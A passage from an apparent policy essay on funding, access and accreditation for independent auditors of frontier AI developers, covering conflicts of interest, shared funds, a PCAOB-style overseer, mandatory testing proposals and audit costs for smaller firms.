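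Accenture also has a large commercial relationship with Anthropic, the company it is evaluating. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is already the biggest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, though it says the money should come from a shared fund or a government. In its criteria for evaluators, published a month later, Anthropic warns against financial or operational dependence on the company under evaluation. Accenture is big enough to survive losing Anthropic's money, which a small testing firm might not be. But it would have to explain a damning report to clients for whom it had installed Claude.

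A shared fund would give a developer less control over its evaluator's income. If an evaluator earns $10 million a year from one developer, and a harsh report raises the chance of losing the contract by 20 percentage points, the report costs the evaluator an average of $2 million in annual income. If five developers paid into a fund that chose the evaluators and renewed their contracts, no single developer could impose that cost, though the five might still do so together if they controlled the fund.

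Money is only part of the problem, because developers also control access. Under its terms with Transluce, OpenAI pays nothing but still decides what material Transluce sees, who sees it and whether Transluce gets access again. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism, even if a charity pays its staff. Independent funding would therefore need to come with a right of access that a developer cannot withdraw when it dislikes a report.

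Brundage and colleagues would start by accrediting AI auditors, with separate endorsements for specialties and a waiting period before auditors could move to or from a developer. A nonprofit with government-approved standards would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. The model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after auditors had failed to expose fraud at the energy company Enron. The board inspects accounting firms' audits and can punish the firms, but audited companies still pay their own auditors.

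An overseer of this kind would not depend on auditors' membership, whereas CREST did when it had to discipline NCC Group. It could also repeat part of the work in a sample of audits, which would catch a careless auditor more reliably than reading reports. But it would need people who know as much about frontier models as the auditors do, and developers and evaluators already compete for them. EconoTimes quotes the policy chief of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, who also says that access is worth little without expertise and repeatable tests.

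In November 2026, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* went beyond voluntary access and outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside frontier developers. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Mandatory access would answer Gyges's complaint that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. The law would also give officials a reason to read the full results, because they would need more than a redacted report to decide whether to block training.

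### The large firms can afford it

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The suspicion is fair, since Amodei runs one of the few companies that could easily comply. A hypothetical $10 million audit would cost 2% of revenue for a developer that had just reached California's $500 million threshold, but only 0.05% for one with $20 billion in revenue. The smaller company would also have to spare some of its few senior researchers to answer the auditors' questions.

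A revenue threshold removes much of this burden by exempting small companies, as California does. It works less well if a small company trains a very dangerous model, so the model's computing power or abilities matter as well as revenue. A law could also charge developers in proportion to their revenue and use the money to pay for everyone's audits. At a rate of 0.05%, a developer with $500 million in revenue would pay $250,000.

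Brundage and colleagues argue that a voluntary system puts responsible companies at a disadvantage. Careful developers pay for thorough audits, while careless ones spend less and make similar safety claims, and customers can't tell the difference. An audit that customers trusted could even help a newcomer without a long record of safe releases, but only if the newcomer could find an affordable auditor.

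Accreditation could protect large auditors in the same way. The EU's rules for threat-led tests, for example, call for references from past assignments, which a new firm cannot have. Accenture could meet almost any demand for staff and paperwork, but SecureBio, a much more specialized organization that also evaluates Anthropic's models, might not be able to. Brundage and colleagues propose specialty endorsements, which would let such a group qualify to test biological risks without auditing an entire company. Several small groups could also combine to do a full audit.
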